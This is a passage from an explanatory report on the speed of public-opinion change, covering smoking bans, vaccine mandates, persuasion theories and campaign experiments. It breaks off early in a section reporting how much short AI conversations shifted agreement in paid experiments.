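Page and Shapiro found that Americans usually responded sensibly to foreign events. Support for a military response tended to rise after news reports that another country had attacked American forces, and fewer people insisted on harsh peace terms when a war was going badly. But they acknowledge that national opinion data cannot show whether people weighed the costs and benefits themselves or followed leaders and experts who had done it for them.

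Page and Shapiro also point out that people respond to events as the media report them, and that governments control much of the information about foreign affairs. One of their examples is the Gulf of Tonkin. In August 1964, the Johnson administration announced that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships there twice in three days, although the second attack almost certainly never happened. Congress then authorised the use of force almost unanimously.

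## Public-health measures: smoking bans, pandemic rules and vaccination

People experience public-health rules directly, at restaurants, schools and clinics, whereas most learn about foreign threats from leaders and the media. American opinion on these rules has changed at different speeds. Support for banning smoking in restaurants rose by 42 percentage points over 23 years. Republican support for requiring schoolchildren to be vaccinated against measles fell by 27 points in six years, while Democratic support stayed the same.

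### Smoking bans

In June 1987, Gallup asked Americans whether restaurants should set aside areas for smoking, ban it totally or have no restrictions. Moore's *Increased Support for Smoking Bans in Public Places* lists nine polls with this wording up to 2005, and Gallup's *Americans Want Smoking Off the Menu at Restaurants* (2010) extends the series by five years. Gallup has also asked whether smoking should be illegal in all public places and whether it should be illegal altogether.

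| Share of Americans who would ban smoking | Start | End | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In restaurants, 1987–2010 | 17% | 59% | +1.8 |
| In workplaces, 1987–2005 | 17% | 41% | +1.3 |
| In hotels and motels, 1987–2005 | 10% | 34% | +1.3 |
| In all public places, 2001–2019 | 39% | 62% | +1.3 |
| Everywhere, 1990–2018 | 14% | 25% | +0.4 |

Support for a ban on smoking in restaurants rose about as fast as support for same-sex marriage, but 91% of Americans already wanted some restriction in 1987. Most of the later change came from people switching their support from separate smoking areas to a total ban, which is a smaller step than dropping opposition to all restrictions.

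Gallup attributes part of the rise to a fall in smoking, from 30% of adults in 1987 to 22% in 2010. In 2005, 31% of smokers wanted a total ban in restaurants, compared with about 60% of nonsmokers. Given that 29-point gap, the eight-point fall in smoking would account for only about two points of the 42-point rise. Growing fear of secondhand smoke better explains the early years. The share of Americans who saw it as a significant health risk rose from 36% in 1994 to 55% in 2010, but most of that increase came before 2000, so it does not explain why support for bans kept rising afterwards.

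Support rose fastest on the question about banning smoking in all public places. Riffkin's *Americans Favor Ban on Smoking in Public, but Not Total Ban* puts support at 31% in 2003, and The New Republic's *Public Opinion On "Smoke-Free" Laws Is Changing* gives 59% for 2011, a rise of 3.5 points per year. The 2003 reading may have been unusually low, since support had been 39% two years earlier. Measured from 2001, the rise was 2.0 points per year. Support then changed little. It was 56% in 2014 and 59% in Gallup's 2018 poll, and Marist Poll quotes a Gallup figure of 62% for 2019.

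Between 2003 and 2005, Republican support for a total smoking ban in restaurants rose from 47% to 62%, while Democratic support rose from 48% to 53%. So Republicans have not always been more opposed to public-health rules than Democrats.

### Support before and after smoking laws

By 2010, half of American states had broad bans on smoking in enclosed public places, nearly all of them passed after 2000. Support for a restaurant ban rose by 1.9 points per year from 1987 to 2001 and by 1.7 points per year from 2001 to 2010, so it was climbing well before most of the laws passed and did not rise faster afterwards. When support jumped nine points between 2003 and 2005, Moore suggested that new state and local restrictions had shifted public culture, but support was still at 54% in 2007.

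The political scientist Julianna Pacheco found that public opinion and smoking bans influence each other. In one study, described in the University of Michigan's *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans*, people were more likely to support a ban the closer they lived to a state that already had one. Politicians in their own states then responded by passing bans. In *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion*, Pacheco found that after a ban took effect, people thought worse of smokers and believed more strongly that second-hand smoke was harmful. Those who had lived under a ban for longer were also more willing to support further restrictions.

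Support for smoke-free workplaces also grew after France banned smoking indoors, even among smokers. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports that the share of smokers in favour rose from 41.5% before the law to 54.3% about a year after it and 68.5% about five years after. Among nonsmokers, support rose from 52.9% to 73.4%. These figures have no comparison group, so the same rise might have happened without the law.

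*Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* reports surveys of employees before and after the city introduced a new smoking law. The results allow a rough comparison between hotels, which had no earlier rule, and the other workplaces, which did. The law should therefore have made the most difference in hotels. The table uses the paper's figures, with the changes in log-odds added.

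| Employees who supported a total workplace ban | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 59.1% | 81.2% | +22.1 | +1.1 |
| Shopping malls | 79.0% | 86.1% | +7.1 | +0.5 |
| Hospitals | 89.5% | 90.8% | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Schools | 85.2% | 93.4% | +8.2 | +0.9 |
| Kindergartens | 88.7% | 96.5% | +7.8 | +1.3 |

Support rose by far more percentage points for hotels than for anywhere else, but it also had the most room to rise there. On the log-odds scale, which allows for this, support changed slightly more for kindergartens than for hotels, and nearly as much for schools. The study is good evidence that support did not fall when the law took effect, but it does little to show that the law caused the rise.

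### Pandemic rules

In the spring of 2020, governors of both parties closed schools and businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19, and large majorities of Democrats and Republicans supported the closures. Like the wartime rallies, this agreement formed within weeks, but it did not extend to every later measure. As pupils returned to school in August 2021, most parents supported mask requirements but were split over vaccine requirements, according to CBS News' *Parents weigh in on returning to school amid COVID-19*.

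The parties were much further apart on getting the vaccine. Gallup's *Far Fewer in U.S. Regard Childhood Vaccinations as Important* reports that in 2021, 90% of Democratic parents said they would vaccinate a child under 12 against Covid once regulators approved it, compared with 19% of Republican parents. The first Covid vaccines reached the American public in December 2020, so this 71-point gap opened within about a year. Twenty years earlier, the parties had differed by four points on whether vaccinating children was extremely important.

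Confidence in older vaccines may have risen at first. *One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that the share of Americans who called routine childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, or about five points per year, then fell to 57% by 2026. But in Pew Research Center polls, the share who thought the measles vaccine carried a low risk of side effects fell from 69% in 2019 to 64% in 2023. The questions and dates differ, so the initial rise is less certain than the later decline.

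Americans continued to judge old and new vaccines separately. In 2023, 88% thought the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine outweighed its risks, and 62% thought the same of the Covid vaccines, according to Axios' *Public trusts childhood vaccines but support for school mandates wanes* (2023).

### Required childhood vaccination

Even so, support for requiring the older vaccines fell. Three pollsters have repeated a question about it and published the answers by party, grouping independents with the party they lean towards.

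| Support for required vaccination | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, December 2019 | 62% | 72% | 53% |
| Gallup, July 2024 | 51% | 69% | 36% |
| Pew, June 2016 | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| Pew, October 2019 | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| Pew, March 2023 | 70% | 85% | 57% |
| Pew, October 2025 | 69% | 86% | 52% |
| Harvard, March 2025 | 79% | 90% | 68% |
| Harvard, March 2026 | 77% | 91% | 65% |

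The Pew figures come from *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025). The Harvard figures come from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *U.S. Adults' Views on Routine Childhood Vaccination* (2025) and its press release *Poll* (2026).

The levels of support differ mainly because the polls ask different questions. Gallup asks whether the government should require all parents to vaccinate their children or "stay out of" it. Pew asks about the MMR vaccine and public schools, and mentions the risk that unvaccinated children pose to others. The Harvard poll first tells respondents that children with medical reasons are exempt and that the question is not about Covid. In 2025, Republican support was 68% in the Harvard poll and 52% in Pew's. A single poll is therefore a poor measure of how many Republicans oppose the requirement,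 though changes within each series are easier to interpret.

In Pew's series, Republican support fell by 6.4 points per year between October 2019 and March 2023, and by 1.9 points per year after that. The earlier fall was too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. As with same-sex marriage, people switching parties cannot explain the change in national support, which fell by 13 points. If Republicans are a little under half of adults, the fall in their support accounts for nearly all of the national fall.

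The pandemic may have accelerated an older decline. In 1991, 81% of Americans favored the requirement when asked the question that Gallup later used. If that poll is comparable with Gallup's, support fell by 0.7 points per year until 2019 and by 2.4 points per year afterwards. But Pew, using its own question, found no change between 2016 and 2019.

National support has been more stable lately. It ranged from 74% to 79% in the Harvard polls from 2021 to 2025 and was 74% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from February 2026, according to CMM's *Poll Finds Americans Trust Vaccines* (2026). Gallup's recent results on the importance of vaccination are similarly stable, though they follow a long decline. The share of Americans who consider it extremely or very important to vaccinate children fell from 94% in 2001 to 84% in 2019 and 69% in 2024, and was 72% in October 2026. Brenan (2026), in *Perceived Importance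 of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*, notes that attitudes remain less favourable than in earlier decades, especially among Republicans. The three-point rise since 2024 would fit a thermostatic response, in which the public wants more of a policy once government supplies less of it, but it is within sampling error.

Walker (2026), in *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*, reports that only 27% of Republicans gave one of those two answers in the latest poll, but this must be the share who answered "extremely important". If Republicans are about 45% of adults and only 27% of them had chosen either answer, the national figure could not have reached 72% even if everyone else had chosen one of the two. Gallup's 2024 figure for "extremely important" among Republicans was 26%, so their view has hardly changed since.

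Republicans turned against requiring the MMR vaccine more than against the vaccine itself. The share of Republicans who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell by 13 points between 2016 and 2025, to 78%, about half the fall in support for requiring it. Yam told The 19th (2025) that Republicans bristle at others "telling me what to do". In the 2025 Harvard poll, the major reasons given by the 518 people who opposed school requirements included parental choice (79%) and doubts about safety (40%).

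### Supporting a rule and obeying it

Support for a rule does not show how many people will follow it, and confidence that the rule can be enforced can change while support stays the same. In Shanghai's hospitals, about 90% of employees supported a total smoking ban both before and after the new law, but the share who thought the rules could be enforced most of the time rose from 59.6% to 78.7%.

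People can also comply with a rule they dislike, or avoid the places where it applies. *Public responses to a comprehensive smoking ban* found that large majorities of smokers opposed a ban after it took effect, and that the number of smokers did not change. The smokers who appeared to spend the most at bars and clubs were the most likely to say they now went less often.

Willingness to vaccinate children has fallen even where support for school vaccine requirements has held up. *Midterm Election Update* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, describes declining childhood vaccination rates and rising exemptions from school requirements, while about three-quarters of adults in other polls still supported those requirements. Both trends can occur together because most adults have no vaccination decision to make. Parents do, and in the 2025 Harvard poll 72% of them supported the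 requirements, compared with 79% of all adults. The share of parents who told Gallup that vaccinating children was extremely important fell from 54% in 2019 to 29% in 2024, a faster decline than among all adults. Measles spreads so easily that outbreaks can occur when only a few percent of families don't vaccinate, which is too few to noticeably change the results of a national poll.

Laws can also change without public support. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general announced that the state would end all vaccine mandates, including those for schools. Most parents in the state wanted schools to keep them, according to KFF's *Most Parents Nationally and in Florida Want Schools to Require Vaccines* (2025).

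### Why the agreement broke down

After the spring of 2020, the virus became more familiar, politicians began to disagree about it, people tired of the restrictions, and vaccines changed the facts. These changes overlapped, so their effects on opinion about Covid rules are hard to separate. Causes are easier to separate in opinion on childhood vaccination, because the vaccines and the school rules stayed much the same until 2025.

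Fatigue is hard to test with these polls, but it cannot be a direct cause of the decline in support for school vaccine rules. States had required the MMR vaccine for decades, and the requirement did not become more burdensome in 2020. Resentment of closures and masks could still have made people suspicious of health rules in general.

Americans also did not report hearing more arguments against vaccines. Gallup found that between 2019 and 2024, the share who had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the disadvantages of childhood vaccines fell from 79% to 63%, while the share who believed vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent rose from 11% to 20%. People may have forgotten what they heard, and the question did not cover whom they heard it from. The source matters because a familiar claim could become more persuasive if a trusted politician repeated it.

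The measles outbreaks of 2025, the worst in more than two decades, partially test whether a visible threat restores support for vaccine requirements. In April, during the outbreaks, 70% of adults favoured requiring the MMR vaccine, up from 63% in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Parental support for school vaccine mandates remains high in US*. Pew used similar wording but found 70% support in 2023 and 69% in October 2025, with support falling further among Republicans. Any effect of the outbreaks was therefore either temporary or too small to appear in both pollsters' results.

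Disagreement among leaders fits the pattern best. Gallup attributes the party gap to Republican politicians doubting medical authorities' advice on Covid while Democratic politicians followed it. Gallup did not test this explanation, and Republican voters might have distrusted the advice anyway. Ashley Kirzinger, KFF's director of survey methodology, told AJC (2025) that five years of polling indicated that party identity drives feelings about vaccines, not the reverse. Kirzinger thought the party divide over Covid vaccines was now affecting views of other vaccines.

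The closest thing to an experiment came in 2025, when a new administration took over the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency. Trust in the agency's recommendations had stayed between 74% and 78% since 2022, but then fell from 77% to 50% in one year, as fast as confidence in the military had risen during the Gulf War. It fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. Democrats had evidently trusted the agency because of who ran it or what it recommended. Both changed at once, so the polls cannot show which mattered more. However, 68% of the public said leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on the recommendations.

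Support for the school vaccine requirement hardly changed that year in either party. Among Democrats, it was 90% before trust collapsed and 91% afterward. In the 2025 Harvard poll, 90% of the requirement's supporters called the vaccines' effectiveness a major reason for their view, while only 49% said the same of trust in government agencies, which may help explain why support held steady. Leaders may have helped divide the parties over vaccination, but by 2025 most people's views on this rule no longer depended on the agency that recommended the vaccines.

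### Speed and durability

The table compares the fastest changes in these series that lasted at least a year.

| Opinion | Period | Points per year | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a smoking ban in all public places | 2003–2011 | +3.5 | Support held, with 62% in 2019 |
| Childhood vaccines are "very safe" | 2019–2022 | About +5 | Most of the gain was gone by 2026 |
| For the school MMR requirement | 2019–2023 | −3.5 | Little change by 2025 |
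| The same, among Republicans | 2019–2023 | −6.4 | A further fall of five points by 2025 |
| Trust in the CDC | 2025–2026 | −27 | No later reading |

National support for the MMR requirement fell as fast as support for public smoking bans had risen. But support for restaurant smoking bans grew among Republicans, Democrats and independents, while support for the vaccine requirement fell only among Republicans. When opinion changes in only one party, it has to change about twice as fast among that party's members to produce the same national change.

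Smoking bans also became part of ordinary life. People could see that restaurants stayed open, and young adults grew up in places where few people smoked indoors. This may have made the change durable, but in Gallup polls from 2011 to 2014, support for a ban in public places was more than ten points lower among adults under 30 than among older groups. Riffkin suggests that they saw less need for a ban because they had seen so little smoking in public. Successful vaccination has a similar drawback, because few parents have ever seen a child with measles.

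## Why some shifts are faster than others

Around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finnish support for joining NATO rose about 280 times as fast as the median American attitude changes. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such differences, including the messages people hear, whom they trust, government policy, party conflict and the moral arguments on each side. Each explanation accounts fairly well for some kinds of change and poorly for others.

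### Receiving a message and accepting it

In Zaller's account of persuasion, a message changes someone's opinion only if the person receives it and then accepts it. The chance of a change is therefore the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{change})=P(\text{receive})\times P(\text{accept}\mid\text{receive})$$

People who follow politics closely receive more political messages but are often less likely to accept each one, because they know more about who stands for what. According to *Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of Zaller's 1992 book, people resist an argument that conflicts with their outlook only if they know enough to notice the conflict.

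The table uses invented figures for a message that conflicts with its audience's values. The quiet version appears in a few newspaper articles, and the loud version is on every television channel for weeks.

| Attention to politics | Accept it if they receive it | Receive the quiet version | Change their minds | Receive the loud version | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 8% | 80% | 64% |
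| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| High | 10% | 90% | 9% | 100% | 10% |

The most attentive people hardly move in either case, although nearly all of them hear the message. The quiet version has the most effect on moderately attentive people, because the least attentive miss it. The loud version reaches everyone, and the least attentive change the most. If the three groups are the same size, the quiet version changes the minds of 14% of the public and the loud version about 40%. *The RAS Model*, a test of Zaller's theory, similarly predicts that attention matters most when a message is neither intense nor familiar.

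Most publics hear more than one side. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, added a second flow of messages that opposes the first. If the two flows are equally loud and persuasive, many people may switch sides while the national figure stays the same. National opinion should therefore move fastest when a message is loud and one-sided. This is hard to test for the same reason that the effects of leaders and events are hard to separate in wartime.

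Acceptance also depends on how firmly people hold their existing opinions. Druckman and Leeper expect change mainly when a persuasive message reaches someone whose opinion is weak. People with strong opinions put more effort into arguing against evidence they dislike, so people with weaker opinions can judge it more objectively. Hearing the same information repeatedly strengthens opinions, which suggests that opinion should change more slowly on old controversies than on new ones. American opinion on abortion fits this prediction, but opinion on marijuana changed quickly after decades of argument.

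Weak opinions are also easy to change back. When opposing messages arrive days or weeks apart, most people give more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one has faded.

### Television news and trusted sources

Some messengers are more persuasive than others. *What Moves Public Opinion?* (Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, 1987) compared them by matching polls with television news. The study used 80 policy questions that pollsters had asked twice in identical words, about three months apart on average. For each question, coders read summaries of the network news from two months before the first poll until the second. They scored each relevant statement or action from −2 (clearly against the policy) to +2 (clearly in favour) and recorded its source. In total, they coded 10,950 items.

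Page and colleagues then estimated how much the second poll's results depended on the first poll's results and on the news from each source. The table shows the estimated effect of a story that appeared between the two polls and was scored +1, meaning it was probably in favour of the policy.

| Source of the story | Change in support, percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
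| News commentators | +4.3 | Yes |
| Experts and research | +3.4 | Yes |
| Events with no clear human author | +0.5 | No |
| The opposition party | +0.4 | Borderline |
| The president | +0.3 | No |
| The president's own party | −0.1 | No |
| Interest groups | −0.4 | Borderline |
| Courts | −2.0 | Yes |

Opinion in the first poll explained more than 85% of the variation in the second, mostly because popular policies were still popular three months later. The average change was only about five points. This doesn't limit news to explaining 15% of changes in opinion. When Page and colleagues analysed the changes themselves, their model explained 57% of the variation, or 41% after adjusting for the number of variables. The lower figure is the better guide, because with so many variables and only 80 questions, even random numbers would explain about 27%.

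A single comment seems unlikely to move public opinion by four points, and Page and colleagues do not take that estimate literally. They doubt, for example, that the newsreader Walter Cronkite ended the Vietnam War with one famous broadcast. Commentators may have voiced a view that was already spreading among journalists and politicians, and the public could have picked it up from many other sources.

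Experts can plausibly shift public opinion quickly. In 1979, while the United States was debating SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, retired generals and arms specialists criticised it on the news. Public support for the treaty fell by 19 points between June and November, a rate of about 46 points per year.

Politicians also influence opinion through elite cues, which are signals from prominent figures about which position to take. If people follow cues from those they trust, popular presidents should be more persuasive than unpopular ones. Page and colleagues estimated that a favourable story from a president with at least 50% approval raised support by about 0.6 points, while one from a less popular president had almost no effect. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but individual cases are consistent with them. For example, Jimmy Carter failed to rally support for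 the SALT II arms control treaty when his approval was at 43% and falling. Page and colleagues think a popular president who keeps pressing an issue can move opinion by five to ten points over several months.

Cues from a divisive leader can change opinion quickly within one party but more slowly in the country as a whole, as may have happened with Republican opinion on school vaccine requirements. If the other party's supporters move equally far in the opposite direction, the national average may not change.

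Events had little direct effect in this study, but this is only limited evidence that leaders, and not events, move opinion during wars, because Page and colleagues' model holds constant what experts, commentators and politicians were saying. If an invasion prompts experts to speak out and they persuade the public, the change counts as an effect of the experts, although the invasion started the process. When Page and colleagues left the other sources out, the estimated effect of events roughly doubled, to 1.1 points per story, and became statistically significant.

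Part of the news effect was temporary. Each favourable story about the president in the two months before the first poll was associated with a fall of about half a point in support for the policy by the second, which suggests that earlier gains were wearing off. Pollsters add to this pattern by asking about a policy while it is in the news and popular. Across the 80 pairs of polls, support for the policy fell by an average of 2.7 points.

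Page and colleagues could assume that network news reached nearly everyone, directly or through friends and newspapers, but a message today may reach a much smaller part of the public. They attributed changes that take decades to forces such as rising education and generational replacement rather than to news.

### When the public pushes back

Opinion can also change because government policy has changed. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in 1995. People have a preferred level of a policy, and they ask for more if the government supplies less than that and for less if it supplies more:

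$$R_t=P^*_t-P_t$$

*P*\* is the level of policy the public prefers, *P* is the current level, and *R* is the relative preference, or the public's demand for more or less policy.

Suppose people's preferred spending on a programme ranges evenly from $80 billion to $120 billion a year, with an average of $100 billion. The government spends $90 billion, so *R* is +10 and 75% of people want more. Over the next four years, spending rises to $94 billion. *R* drops to +6, and only 65% still want more. Support for higher spending has fallen by 2.5 points per year, ten times the median rate in the General Social Survey, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much to spend. A pollster who asked people to name the right amount would find no change.

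The thermostatic model predicts fast changes that later reverse, such as the rise and fall in support for American defence spending between 1978 and 1982. It also suggests that support for a policy can drop after a campaign for it succeeds, because people who wanted a little more may now have enough.

The model's main weakness is that it seems to require a well-informed public, and few people know whether spending on a given programme went up last year. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people guess the direction of policy from the president's party. Americans generally know that Democrats favour more government and Republicans less, so they can assume that policy is moving left under a Democrat and right under a Republican. For example, the public saw Barack Obama's health care law as strongly liberal, although its central feature came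 from a conservative think tank and it resembled a Republican governor's plan in Massachusetts.

If Atkinson and colleagues are right, opinion should drift away from the president's party whatever the government does. In an early version of the analysis, it did so on 20 of 21 issues that have long divided the parties. About half of the 21 results were statistically significant on their own. The typical drift was just under half a point per year, on indexes that combine answers to several survey questions. Opinion on defence drifted fastest, at 2.4 points per year.

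This drift is compatible with the evidence that popular presidents win people over, because a president campaigns for a few policies at a time, while the drift covers dozens of issues over a whole term. A president could gain five points of support for one bill and still leave office with the public less sympathetic to the party's general approach.

### Partisan, nonpartisan and cultural issues

If both parties take the same position on an issue, people cannot use the president's party to guess the direction of policy. Atkinson and colleagues therefore divide issues into three types and expect opinion to behave differently on each.

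| Type of issue | Examples | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Taxes, health care, business regulation | Opinion moves against the president's party, then back when the other party takes over |
| Nonpartisan | Space exploration, national parks | Opinion is stable, or moves without regard to who is president |
| Cultural shift | Equal rights for Black people, women and gay people | Opinion moves in one direction for decades |

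The book uses 27 series of opinion data, each covering at least 40 years. In the early analysis, which also used combined indexes, support for racial equality rose by 0.35 points per year between 1947 and 2010, support for women's equality by 0.44 between 1973 and 2008, and support for gay rights by 0.68 between 1978 and 2010.

These rates are close to the half-point drift on partisan issues, but opinion on the cultural issues kept moving in the same direction. On partisan issues, opinion drifts about four points against a party during eight years in office, and eight years of the other party can undo that. Support for gay rights rose 0.68 points per year, gaining about 22 points in 32 years. So a shift that looks dramatic in hindsight may not have been unusually fast in any single year.

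Wlezien and Stuart Soroka think the public responds to policy on issues it considers important. Atkinson and colleagues argue that party conflict matters more. Crime and Social Security, the national pension programme, help to separate the two explanations because Americans care about both issues but the parties have usually offered similar policies on them. In the early analysis, opinion on neither issue clearly reacted to the president's party, which favours Atkinson and colleagues' explanation.

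The researchers sorted the issues already knowing how opinion had moved, which is the weakness of this approach. Someone forecasting opinion on a new issue would have to decide in advance whether it was a cultural shift, and the theory includes few clues for doing so beyond social movements and major events. Atkinson and colleagues also expect cultural shifts to be lasting and independent of party cues. The fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage since 2022 does not fit this expectation, and the thermostatic model does not explain it well either. Support slipped while a Democrat was president, as the model predicts, but it continued to fall under a Republican.

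### Arguments about harm and fairness

Moral argument theory tries to predict both the direction and the speed of a cultural shift. According to the theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if the arguments with broad appeal support it better than they support the opposite view. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) predicts that an opinion with this advantage will gradually spread, and that it will spread faster if the advantage is larger.

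Their mathematical model has two types of people. "Liberals" respond only to the arguments with broad appeal, and "conservatives" respond equally to both kinds. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *p* the share of the whole public. In each period, people have a chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion, and a chance *s* of switching if they disagreed with it. The advantage *a*, between 0 and 1, makes liberals less likely to switch away from the advantaged opinion:

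$$\Delta l=ds\,[\,p(1-l)-(1-a)(1-p)\,l\,]$$

$$\Delta c=ds\,(p-c)$$

Suppose the public is half liberal and half conservative, and both groups are evenly divided on an issue. Let *d* be 0.5 per year, *s* 0.2 and *a* 0.4. In the first year, 2.5% of liberals switch to the advantaged opinion and 1.5% switch away from it, so its support among liberals rises by one point. Among conservatives, 2.5% switch each way, so their split stays the same. National support therefore rises by half a point. From the second year, conservatives hear the advantaged opinion slightly more often than the alternative, because more liberals now hold it, and start to shift toward it too.

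To test the theory, Strimling and colleagues asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side of 33 moral issues. Participants in the two countries gave nearly identical answers. The researchers compared scores based on these answers with survey trends from 94 societies. The last column of the table converts the trends from log-odds into percentage points for an evenly divided public.

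| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in log-odds per decade | Points per year at 50% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 | +1.6 |
| Immigrants should have the same rights | 0.47 | −0.24 | −0.6 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 | +0.9 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 | +1.3 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | +0.24 | +0.6 |
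| Lying can be justified | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.2 |

Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and rate of change was 0.63, so the arguments account for about 40% of the differences in speed. Opinion on immigrants' rights moved in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, and acceptance of soft drugs grew much faster than its modest argument advantage would suggest. The theory predicts slow change when both sides have strong arguments about harm or fairness. Strimling gives euthanasia and a ban on pornography as examples in Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*.

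Declining religion or rising education could also explain the correlation, even if fairness arguments persuaded nobody. Either could have weakened arguments from authority, loyalty and purity, and opinions that relied on those three lost ground just as consistently, with a correlation of −0.65. Experiments can test persuasion more directly, but earlier ones gave mixed results. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues and found some support for the theory.

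Forecasts are a harder test, because researchers cannot adjust them after seeing the result. Before the 2021 General Social Survey came out, Strimling and colleagues used argument advantage to predict how American opinion would change from 2018. They got the direction right on 68% of 60 questions, compared with 60% for extending past trends and an expected 50% for guessing. They did less well on the size of the changes, with a typical error of 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change.

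The forecasts were worst on questions about race, policing and the free speech of extremists, after a year of protests and the attack on the Capitol. Without 14 such questions, the success rate rises to 76%, but the researchers chose which ones to remove after seeing the results. Argument advantage also performed better over a longer period. When the researchers applied it to data up to 2010, it predicted opinion in 2018 with a typical error of 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for a forecast of no change.

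The theory cannot explain why a trend starts or reverses, because it assumes that arguments have a constant effect. Arguments about fairness presumably favoured gay rights in 1985 as much as in 1995, but American adults became less accepting of gay sex before 1991 and more accepting afterwards.

### Campaigns and advertising

Political campaigns are the most direct attempts to speed up opinion change, and researchers have tested many of them with randomised experiments. Typically, a campaign visits, calls or writes to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later compare them with voters it left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero in both sets. Some campaigns persuaded voters when they made contact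 long before election day, but the effect faded.

Advertising has similarly small effects. During the 2016 presidential race, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people watched either campaign advertisements or an unrelated advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement changed ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was less than one percentage point and too small to distinguish from zero. Effects were about equally small for Democrats and Republicans, and for attacks and positive messages, so the low average did not come from large effects that cancelled out.

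Voters are hard to persuade in general elections because they know the candidates' parties, many have firm opinions, and they hear from both sides for months. Zaller's model and Druckman and Leeper's work on weak opinions would both predict little change. Results from this setting are weaker evidence about persuasion on unfamiliar policy questions, on which people have heard few arguments.

Better targeting can also increase the effect. The canvassing group Working America ran early experiments to find which voters its conversations persuaded, then concentrated on similar people. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations compared with targeting based on polls and intuition. Conversations with 5% of the state's voters would have made the extra gain about 0.3 percentage points statewide.

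Small effects can add up, but fading limits the total. Suppose a campaign's monthly message raises national support by half a percentage point each time. If none of the effect fades, support rises by six points in a year. If half of the accumulated gain disappears each month, the gain levels off at one percentage point. An equally effective opposing campaign would cancel the gain.

The experiments measure what one more message does to people who have already heard many, so they don't show that campaigning as a whole is useless. A side that stopped campaigning altogether might lose ground. Some worthwhile effects are also too small for experiments to find. A simple comparison of two groups would need nearly 700,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 points, which is how far the median attitude moves in a year.

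### Conditions that speed or slow change

| Condition | Effect on speed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People's existing opinions are weak | Faster, but changes often fade | Strong, from many experiments |
| A sudden threat reaches everyone at once | Much faster, and sometimes lasting | Strong on speed; researchers disagree about the role of leaders |
| Experts or commentators favour one side | Faster over weeks or months | Moderate, from 80 pairs of polls; the cause is uncertain for commentators |
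| A popular president promotes a policy | Somewhat faster | Weak, because the estimate is not statistically significant |
| Government supplies more of a policy | Demand for still more falls, then recovers if policy reverses | Moderate to strong on issues that divide American parties |
| Party leaders take opposite sides | Can be faster within a party, but slower nationally | Moderate, from polls that cannot fully separate leaders from voters |
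| Harm and fairness arguments favour one side | Faster over decades | Moderate, from 33 issues and partly successful forecasts |
| More people know someone the issue affects | Gradually faster | Moderate, mainly from panel data on same-sex marriage |
| Campaigns contact voters or advertise in a general election | Little or no change | Strong for choice of candidate, weak for unfamiliar issues |

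## How much conversations with AI change minds

Campaign visits and advertisements barely change votes in general elections, but short conversations with AI have had much larger effects in experiments. A chat of about ten minutes typically raises agreement with a policy by around ten points on a 0-to-100 scale, though this does not mean that 10% of people change sides. Researchers paid the participants to have these conversations. When a chatbot instead included its arguments in people's everyday use over eight weeks, their opinions hardly changed.

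### What ten points means

In most of these experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Researchers compare their ratings with a control group's and report the difference in "percentage points". Pollsters use the same term for a change in the share of people who support something, so it is clearer to call differences in ratings "scale points".

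Suppose anyone who answers above 50 counts as a supporter, and a conversation raises everyone's answer by ten scale points. The change in support depends on people's initial answers.

| Answers before the conversation | Support before | Support after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 20, half at 80 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 10 to 90 | 50% | 62.5% | +12.5 |
| Spread evenly from 40 to 60 | 50% | 100% | +50 |

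Only people who started within ten points below the middle change sides. If *G*(*x*) is the share of people who answer *x* or less beforehand, and everyone moves up by *d*, support rises by

$$\Delta S=G(50)-G(50-d)$$

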